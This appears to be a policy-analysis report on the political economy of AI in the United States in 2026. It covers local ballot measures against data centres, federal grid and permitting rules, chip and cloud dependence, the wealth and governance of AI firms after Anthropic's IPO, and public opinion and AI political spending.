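A city or county council usually decides first on a data centre, by zoning the land. Opponents can speak at hearings, sue or, in many places, collect signatures to put the council's decision to a public vote. MultiState, which tracks state and local legislation, describes such a referendum as "essentially a veto by the people". In Frederick County, Maryland, organisers collected enough signatures to force a referendum on an ordinance that opened 2,600 acres to data centres.

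The local utility then has to connect the site, and the regional grid operator studies whether existing lines and power stations can handle the extra demand. In PJM's region these studies take about two years. Residents have fewer ways to intervene at this stage, but a utility can itself obstruct a project. Utility Dive reported in August that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a data centre.

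### Rates, water and taxes

State utility commissions decide how much households pay for new power lines and power stations. Households are most at risk when a utility builds for a data centre that never opens. The Energy Department argues that tracking delayed and cancelled projects would help charge the costs to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Opponents can contest a utility's proposed rates before the commission, and in some states they can vote the commissioners out. Georgia elects its five commissioners, and Democrats took control of the commission in November for the first time since 1996, after a long dispute over data centres and electricity bills.

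Water for cooling usually comes from a local supplier, but state agencies often license large withdrawals and the discharge of used water. In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027. Companies can reduce this dependence with cooling systems that recirculate water, though these tend to use more electricity. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, roughly what 1,700 households use.

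State legislatures grant sales-tax exemptions, which are valuable because the chips in a data centre can cost far more than the building. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection that the Texas exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Local councils can also reduce a project's property tax or issue bonds for it. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval for special tax districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). A developer that loses a tax break can still build the data centre, but may find another town cheaper.

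Fragmented regulation, which Thelen thought had helped Uber, also helps a data centre's opponents, because they can stop a project at a given site by blocking any one of the permissions it needs. But the developer can still build elsewhere if another place is willing to approve the project.

### The votes of November 3

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and in 40 of them the side that wanted limits won. Ohio alone held 21. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the results for Ballotpedia:

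| Result | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Prohibit all data centres |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Prohibit most data centres, or only large ones |
| Approved moratoriums | 3 | Stop development for six months |
| Approved zoning, public-vote or financial rules | 5 | Add conditions |
| Rejected rezonings and similar proposals | 6 | Deny a site or project the approval it sought |
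| Advisory votes against data centres | 9 | None in law |

So 31 of the 40 defeats had some legal force. Mahoney therefore goes too far in saying that voters in these places banned construction or halted every planned facility. Many of the bans, particularly in Ohio, apply only above 25 megawatts, about what 20,000 homes use. A small data centre could still open, but not the kind that AI firms want for training their best models.

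The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple verdict on data centres. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that the city had already made room for.

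Published totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) includes six votes from earlier in the year, all for limits, and so counts 46 results against data centres and one in favour. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) also gives 46, which matches the count for the year, although it sounds like an election-night total. Its figure of "at least 17" outright bans on large sites matches the sum of Bonatesta's full and partial bans. Mahoney's "nearly 40" comes from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes only measures whose question is itself about data centres. A lobbying firm's survey, also titled *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), reaches 50 by adding three votes then due in December.

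Two of the December votes have since been in favour of data centres, bringing the year's total to 46 against and three in favour. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre on December 1. But construction had already begun, and the vote was about how to finance the project. Voters may be more willing to support a data centre when they expect to have one anyway and the vote affects what the town gets from it.

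### How quickly opposition grew

In an NBC News exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. These positions differ, since people who oppose a data centre nearby may accept one elsewhere, and people who favour a temporary ban may want a pause only while the state writes better rules. Local campaigns against data centres can appeal to either group.

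The ballot measures show how quickly the opposition organised. In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed five local votes for the whole year. Ballotpedia (2026) had counted at least eight by August 11 and 38 by September. Part of that rise reflects the calendar, because campaigners collect signatures over the summer for a November vote. Opinion may also have been hostile before anyone organised it. But residents started most of these campaigns. Petitions put 31 of the 38 measures on the ballot, and local governments referred the other seven.

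Politicians of both parties have sought to restrict new data centres. In September the administration of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, stopped issuing environmental permits for new sites, though the state was the country's largest data-centre market. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, by Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, looked at 20 nominees in the ten largest markets that were electing a governor. Nine wanted a pause on construction and the other 11 wanted stricter conditions, with little difference between the parties.

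### How much capacity is at stake

Most of the capacity figures published after the election describe states, not the 41 local measures. Stock and Thornton's figure of about 40% is the share of pending US capacity in states whose newly elected governors had promised to stop or pause construction. *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026) gives 37% for states where Democrats won the governorship from Republicans. Goldman Sachs, cited by Stanciuc, estimated 45% for states likely to restrict data centres. The three groups of states overlap, so the figures cannot be added, and none of them measures how much capacity has been blocked.

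The best available estimate of delays from local restrictions predates the November votes. In September, SemiAnalysis found about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with such restrictions, but expected delays to only 1.5 gigawatts. Most of the projects already had legal protection or would not need the suspended permit until after the pause ended. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and does not publish the full model, so outsiders cannot easily check these numbers. Part of the September total came from temporary pauses, which are easier to wait out than permanent bans.

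### What companies can do about it

The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, and fewer than 50 of them voted on data centres in 2026. Only some of the others have enough land and a strong enough grid, but a developer that is turned down in one place can usually look for another. AI firms also often rent their data centres, so a rejection may first hurt a specialist developer such as Applied Digital, while the AI firm rents space elsewhere.

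A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own power, usually with gas turbines. But turbines need air permits, and the Texas freeze covers those permits too. Companies can also pay for concessions. Barkin and colleagues think most of the conditions candidates proposed would raise costs without stopping projects, because a developer can fund a grid upgrade, change its cooling system or negotiate an agreement with the town. Some developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have begun dropping the secrecy agreements that angered many residents.

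Companies can appeal to a higher level of government, as Uber did in Texas. In 2016, Austin's voters refused to relax the city's background checks on drivers, and Uber and Lyft suspended their services there. The state legislature overrode the city the following year, and both companies returned. Data-centre developers could ask a friendly legislature to override local bans in the same way. But the incoming governor of Texas wants a statewide moratorium on data centres. In Ohio, a proposed constitutional amendment would ban those above 25 megawatts. Its supporters missed this year's deadline for signatures and are aiming for a vote in November 2027.

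### Help from Washington

President Trump tried to speed up data center construction with an executive order in July 2025. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or at least $500 million of investment, among others. It told federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews, make federal land available and consider loans, grants and tax incentives. The order helps most where a project needs a federal permit or can use federal land. It does not give companies local zoning approval, and none of the measures on the November ballot concerned an approval that the order could provide.

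The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has moved more slowly than the administration wanted. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked it to act on connecting large users to the grid. He wanted a final decision by April 30, 2026, according to ACEG (2026), a group that campaigns for more power lines. Instead, on June 18 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones.

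The orders changed no grid operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) reports that this caution protected FERC, for the moment, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority. But Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

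FERC's suggestions would help data centres in some ways but raise their costs in others. RMI's *Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders* lists 60-to-90-day studies and new kinds of service for data centres that can cut their electricity use when the grid is strained. The utility serving a data centre would also have to provide financial security for any lines built for the centre, so that other customers would not pay for them if the project failed.

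The grid operators filed their plans on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM (2026) proposed studying new power stations and large users together, which it says would cut the process from two years to one. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues on behalf of an association of corporate electricity buyers, some of the intended beneficiaries, that the plan would slow down new connections. Interested parties have until about December 15 to respond, so as of early December the new rules are still proposals.

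State authority also limits FERC. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers. The June orders do not apply to utilities outside the six regions, and most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction. Congress could go further. A 1996 law already stops local governments from using their control of masts to ban mobile-phone service, and a similar law for data centres would remove residents' most effective way to oppose them.

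### Chips and rented computers

AI firms depend heavily on a few other companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Uber did not depend on other companies to this degree, because it could run its service on ordinary phones and servers.

Governments can use these few suppliers to control the industry. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions mostly hurt Nvidia and Chinese AI developers, and may help American AI firms by holding back their competitors. Anthropic has publicly supported the controls, while Nvidia has lobbied against them. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

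US export controls also affect where American firms can build. OpenAI plans to use a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, but Nvidia needs an American licence to send its best chips there. An AI firm that builds abroad to avoid local opposition in Ohio could therefore still depend on the US Commerce Department to approve the chip exports.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid depending on any one of the platform firms that rent them computing power. In late 2025, Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips and agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, while keeping Amazon as its main provider. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft alone, signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

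A cloud provider can seriously harm a customer by cutting it off. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which stayed offline for about a month. Anthropic and OpenAI are much more valuable customers, and a cloud company would lose a great deal by cutting them off. But a government might have its own reasons to do so. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, taken literally, could have stopped all three from renting it computers. Anthropic might have survived losing its defence customers, but it could not have run Claude for long without data centres.

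This dependence makes the mixed cases stronger than the pure AI firms. Google designs its own AI chips and owns many data centres, although it still needs TSMC to make the chips and towns to approve the buildings. Meta also owns data centres, and both companies can pay for years of delay with their advertising profits, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do.

### Do local vetoes limit the industry or only move it?

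So far, local opposition seems mostly to have moved data centres and raised their cost. SemiAnalysis expected local restrictions to delay less than a tenth of the capacity they covered. It also estimated that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the 20 largest state markets in 2027 was already under construction, so most new bans will come too late to stop it.

State governments could do much more than local ones to limit the national total, because a company can replace a site in Piqua more easily than it can replace Texas. The effect would probably show from 2028. SemiAnalysis expected the country to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and builders had not started on most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30% of this. The state's grid operator aims to report on its review of connection requests on December 10, and Abbott could still reopen permitting before he leaves office in January.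 If approvals instead wait for new laws to take effect in late summer, the freeze will have lasted nearly a year.

The 2028 total alone will not show whether permits were the limit, because a chip shortage or a loss of investor confidence could also slow construction. Researchers would need to track each blocked project and record whether it reappears in the next county, another state or abroad, how long that takes and how much more it costs. If most of the capacity held up in Texas reopened elsewhere within a year, the vetoes would mainly have moved the industry. Rental prices for computing power would help to separate the causes. Prices should fall if investors had lost interest, but if permits were the obstacle, they should rise while finished chips sat in warehouses for lack of anywhere to plug them in.

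## How fast AI wealth is growing and what it buys

Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each, but neither has an advertising business that could fund it through years of blocked permits. Amodei and others expect wealth on that scale to bring political influence. This would set AI firms apart from the platforms only if they are getting rich faster than the platforms did and the extra money can change something that the platforms' money could not.

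### Four companies at the same age

Anthropic started in early 2021 and went public in November 2026, at almost exactly the same age as Google when it went public in August 2004. OpenAI started in December 2015 and is now about as old as Google was in mid-2009 or Facebook was at the end of 2014.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Axios estimated that Anthropic's initial share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (cited in Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $1.25 trillion, based on a funding round that was still under way. The table compares these figures with figures from the platforms' filings and lobbying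 disclosures, converted roughly into 2026 dollars.

| Company | Age | Revenue in the quarter | Valuation | Federal lobbying in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Nearly 6 | $17bn | $1,500bn | About $3m |
| Google, mid-2004 | Nearly 6 | $1.2bn | $41bn | About $0.1m |
| Facebook, late 2009 | Nearly 6 | $0.3bn | $16bn | $0.3m |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Nearly 11 | $10bn | $1,250bn | About $3m |
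| Google, mid-2009 | Nearly 11 | $8.6bn | $210bn | $4m |
| Facebook, late 2014 | Nearly 11 | $5.5bn | $310bn | $13m |

Lobbying figures cover the latest full calendar year, which is 2025 for the AI firms. Facebook's revenue for late 2009 is its quarterly average for that year, and its valuation at that time comes from a private investment.

Anthropic is far ahead of both platforms on every measure. Its revenue is about 14 times what Google's was at the same age. OpenAI's revenue is slightly above Google's in 2009, but investors value OpenAI at about six times as much. So Anthropic is growing rich faster than the platforms did, while the case for OpenAI depends mostly on what investors expect.

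Age is a crude basis for comparison, though. OpenAI spent its first years as a non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell, and launched ChatGPT, its first popular product, only four years ago. Counting from that launch, it has grown much faster than Google or Facebook did. Comparing by age also makes Anthropic's growth look more impressive than it is, because its founders came from OpenAI and started with methods that others had spent years developing. The Straits Times notes that the two firms have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the comparison between them is less exact than it looks in the table.

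AI firms' lobbying has not grown in line with their wealth. In 2025 OpenAI spent less on lobbying than either platform had at the same age. Anthropic spent much more than Google did in its early years, but Google had no Washington office until 2005. At the time, internet companies and Congress largely ignored each other.

### Revenue, profit and paper wealth

Google had been profitable since 2001 and made about $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2009. OpenAI is losing money on a scale that neither platform did at a similar age. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. That is down from about $2.60 in 2025, when it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up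 for an IPO*). OpenAI does not have to publish its accounts, and most of these numbers come from unnamed people who have seen them. The Wall Street Journal judges that the company is still far from profitable (cited in Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Anthropic is close to breaking even, despite a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of that loss came from money Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, which became worth more as the company's value rose. Accounting rules treat the increase as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out over those six months.

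Operating results leave this effect out and are a better guide to the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Matching its employees' charitable donations added another $2 billion expense, which again used no cash.

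Paper wealth is the largest of these quantities and the least reliable. On November 19, Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares rose from the offer price of $83 to $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's value fell by roughly $325 billion from the day's peak to the close, more than Facebook's total value at the end of 2014. Nobody could have spent that money on politics, because trying to sell a large part of the company would have driven down the price.

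But a high valuation does help a company raise cash. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any in history. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), 97% of the shares on sale were new, so nearly all of the money was to go to the company rather than its existing owners. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line.

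### Who decides how to spend it

Anthropic's founders will keep most of the votes even if they give away most of their wealth. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so a platform company that invests on those terms gets a claim on Anthropic's profits but little formal say over its politics.

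The trust is a weaker check than its right to elect the board suggests. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. But the founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it.

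Founders already control some of the big technology platforms. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outside shareholders cannot pass a resolution on lobbying or political donations if the founders oppose it, and the same will be true at Anthropic.

Anthropic's complete separation of votes from wealth is new. At Google and Facebook, the founders' extra votes came with their shares, so a founder who sold or gave away those shares lost the votes. In 2016 Facebook tried to get round this with a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away nearly all his wealth and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Anthropic had such an arrangement from its first day as a public company. Each co-founder has pledged to give away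 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that they can do so without losing any control.

The founders might keep their political influence even if the pledges reduce their wealth. American charities cannot support candidates, but they can pay for research, policy fellowships, public campaigns and limited lobbying. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $400 million to non-profits that helped local officials run the 2020 election. Many Republicans saw this as interference, and more than two dozen states responded by banning or restricting private money for election offices.

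OpenAI has no comparable founder vote, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board. But a company's formal structure governs only the company's money, and much of the AI industry's political money comes from individuals. Greg Brockman did not need the foundation's permission to help fund Leading the Future. As shares in these firms make more employees rich, more people will be able to make similar donations, and they will not all support the same side.

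### A tenth of one percent

A small fraction of Anthropic's value would far exceed what the whole AI industry spends on elections. Leading the Future began with about $100 million. Meta has reportedly put $65 million into its own committees, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. If later gifts brought all AI super PAC spending in 2026 to $300 million, 0.1% of Anthropic would still be worth five times as much, or $1.5 billion at the initial share price. That would pay for five campaigns the size of the one for Proposition 22, even after adjusting that campaign's cost for inflation.

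Anthropic could pay such a sum with about 1% of the cash it had available before it went public. When Google went public, 0.1% of its value was about $41 million in today's money, too little to pay for one such campaign.

But a lack of money seldom limited the platforms' political influence. In mid-2009 Google had about $19 billion in cash and securities, and it had spent less than $3 million on federal lobbying in 2008. It could easily have afforded ten times as much lobbying if its managers had believed that this would bring ten times as much influence.

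They may have been right to hold back, because the first dollar of political spending usually buys more than the last. Raquel Alexander and two colleagues estimated in 2009 that American companies lobbying for a temporary tax cut on foreign profits had gained an average of $220 for each dollar they spent. Once a company has hired people who know the tax committee and can explain what the company wants, another fifty lobbyists do little to improve the argument. The committee's members still have limited time and the same voters to answer to.

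Election advertising has similar limits. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaigning. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections, where most people follow their party. They found effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels. So a rich AI firm would get more from spending in a primary that few people follow than from spending the same amount on a presidential race.

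Large sums can also become a campaign issue. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on the April 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The other side made Musk's money a central theme, and his candidate lost by ten points, though the candidate might have lost anyway.

AI firms' political spending can also cancel out. Anthropic and Brockman have funded groups with opposing views on regulation, so if each side doubled its spending, the industry's total would double but the balance between them would stay the same. Extra money is more likely to help the firms on issues where they agree.

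Very large fortunes may matter most for buying things that smaller ones cannot. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, which gave him control over what hundreds of millions of people see. No lobbying budget could have done that. An AI firm or its founders could similarly buy a television network, fund a large share of university research on AI policy, or offer towns enough money to accept data centres they would otherwise refuse. The platforms had the money for some of this in their later years, but AI firms have it much earlier, while legislators are still writing the basic rules for their industry. This is the best argument that the speed of their growth matters politically.

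### What the economy would lose

AI firms' spending could also give them structural power, because the sums going into data centres look large enough to worry any government. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. It projects that American investment in the buildout will average 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the country spent on building its canals, railways or highways.

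So far, AI spending has raised economic output by much less than the amount spent. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the building boom, and estimates that data-centre construction by itself had raised US output by only about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it. The United States was also close to full employment already, so some of the extra demand led to higher interest rates, which discourage other investment, such as housing.

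Furman found that the rise in share prices mattered more than the construction. People who own shares feel richer and spend more. Together, higher share prices and construction had raised output by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. Furman warns that the estimates come from a single model, which leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. But other evidence suggests that such gains are still modest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs.

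These figures imply a weaker kind of structural power than BMW has in Hungary. A Hungarian minister can count the workers at a car factory and knows which towns would suffer if it closed. Losing half a million American jobs would be serious, but those jobs are spread across the country. Many are in shops and restaurants whose owners don't know that their business depends on AI shares, so they are unlikely to lobby for OpenAI.

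Share prices affect more people directly. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. About six in ten American adults own shares, often through a retirement account, though the richest tenth own nearly nine-tenths of the total. A president who judges his success by the stock market has a reason to avoid anything that might lower those seven companies' share prices.

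This mostly protects chipmakers and platform firms. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic has had them for only a few weeks. Officials worried about the market would hesitate to pass a law that threatened AI spending as a whole. They would have much less reason to spare one firm whose customers could move to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when it stopped using Claude.

### Investors who can leave

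AI firms cannot freely threaten to disinvest, because they need others to keep investing in them. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The rest would have to come from lenders and outside investors. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The total includes long leases, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) put at $417 billion in October.

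On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, about whether AI spending would pay off, and that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. No one can say how much of the fall was due to the election, because these worries arrived together and those about financing and returns would have existed whoever had won.

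The sequence fits Lindblom's account, with voters electing politicians who favour restrictions and markets falling before those politicians have passed anything. If the new Congress becomes more cautious about data centres, the industry will have gained from a punishment it did not have to organise. But the fall also shows how exposed AI firms are to investors leaving. A carmaker that dislikes a new government can build its next factory elsewhere with its own profits, while an AI firm's investors may leave before it can move.

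The sell-off affected some firms more than others. Two weeks later Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range, and they rose on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows. OpenAI was struggling more. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early December its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below what it had hoped for, and Landymore cites a Financial Times report that it was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. It has put off going public until 2027. A firm in that position needs officials' goodwill, because a hostile law could scare off investors it is still trying to persuade.

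### Would the government step in?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing for chips. She soon withdrew the idea, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI did not want guarantees. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five leading AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

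Past crises mostly support Sacks. The US government rescued banks in 2008 because one failing bank could bring down others and stop ordinary businesses from borrowing. It rescued General Motors and Chrysler because their collapse would have eliminated many jobs in a few states. It did nothing comparable for internet companies when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after 2000. AI firms look more like the internet companies, since they employ few people and have close competitors.

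The way the industry borrows could change that. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures, private loans and companies set up to own a single project. These arrangements bring in more money but make it harder to see who would bear the losses. They also leave many lenders dependent on the same few tenants. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, the owners of its data centres might default on loans from banks, insurers and pension funds. Officials could then feel forced to act, but they could protect the lenders without saving OpenAI, as with any bankrupt tenant, and another company could take over the buildings.

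Shielding the AI industry from new costs is cheaper for a government than rescuing it, and attracts less attention. In April 2025 the Trump administration exempted computers, servers and many chips from its new tariffs. The exemption also covered smartphones, which spared consumers, so AI was at most part of the reason. But such an exemption is worth a great deal to companies that import most of their equipment. Officials who fear a falling market are more likely to help in this way than by giving public money to a firm worth a trillion dollars.

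### How to tell whether wealth became influence

Anthropic's share sale creates an unusual opportunity to test the effect of money on Congress. The company raised $81.3 billion within a few weeks, while OpenAI was struggling to raise a quarter as much, and the two firms want different things from Congress on some points. If money sways Congress, lawmakers should move towards Anthropic's position on those points during 2027, and those its donors helped should move the most. The test would have to compare each member with their own earlier record, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon complicates the test, since it could make some Republicans oppose whatever the company supports.

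Better evidence of a firm's influence would come from cases where it got something that its rivals opposed and most voters disliked. In other cases, it is hard to tell whether the firm's influence mattered or its argument would have won anyway. Drafts of bills would also help, because researchers could see whether a company's wording entered the text after the company hired a committee's former staff or paid for a think tank's work. Disclosure rules cover lobbying and most super PAC donations but reveal much less about charities and private companies, so a founder who gives away 80% of a fortune could be harder to track than one who spends it on campaign advertising.

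Researchers could study structural power by watching what officials do when share prices fall. Before the November sell-off, several incoming governors promised to pause data-centre construction. If they weaken the pauses and cite the market, fear of lost investment will have changed a policy that lobbying did not. If the governors go ahead and investment moves to other states, the firms' ability to build elsewhere will have protected them more than their wealth.

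## Public hostility and AI money in the 2026 US elections

The big technology platforms were popular when they first became politically important. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country, while 17% thought it was negative. By 2019 those figures were 50% and 33%. The platforms won many of their early political fights before opinion turned.

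AI never had such a period of goodwill. When Pew asked Americans in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life, 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. By August 2023, 52% were more concerned and only 10% more excited. In a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, just 17% of Americans wanted greater use of AI in everyday life (cited in Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

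In an October 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the industry's favourite argument against regulation.

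Other polls had similar results. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, the research site Our World in Data compared five surveys of American opinion on AI, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. One badly worded question therefore can't explain the hostility, though people who dislike AI may not vote on that basis.

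Semafor's *The year tech started losing* contrasts how candidates talk about technology in the 2026 campaigns with how they talked about it in earlier ones, when they promised rural broadband and a laptop on every school desk.

### Many users, few defenders

Culpepper and Thelen's theory may explain why politicians are not yet protecting AI firms, even though OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Elected officials ought to fear upsetting so many people, but users defend a company only when they expect to lose something. Most of the AI safety bills before American legislatures would make developers test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. The average ChatGPT user would notice no difference, so a legislator who votes for such a bill has no angry users to worry about.

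Politicians may be more protective when a government takes a chatbot away. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. This fits the theory quite well, because an independent regulator issued the order and an elected politician took the users' side. But it is only one case, and OpenAI still had to make changes before restoring the service.

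Competition also weakens users' attachment to any one firm. Californians who lost access to Uber could switch to Lyft, but Lyft wanted the same law as Uber. If a rule drove OpenAI out, ChatGPT users could switch to Claude or Gemini, whose owners might be happy with that rule.

The theory also requires people to like the product they depend on, and in this respect AI may be more like household electricity than Amazon. Many people encounter AI without choosing it, because their employer has bought it or a company uses it to handle customer service. Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen on "the inescapability of AI systems that no one asked for".

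AI firms have not tried very hard to organise their users either, and none is known to have put anything like Uber's protest button in its chatbot. If one did, its users might well ask for AI to be both available and safe, as Uber's riders seem to have asked of Uber. AI firms could still gain platform power if a law threatened to make chatbots much worse or more expensive.

### The method that AI donors copied

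AI donors had no loyal users to call on, so they borrowed a method from the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. Fairshake attacked a few opponents and spent smaller amounts helping friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements hardly ever mentioned cryptocurrency. A voter might see an attack on a candidate's character or record, but only the candidate and other politicians would understand the reason for it.

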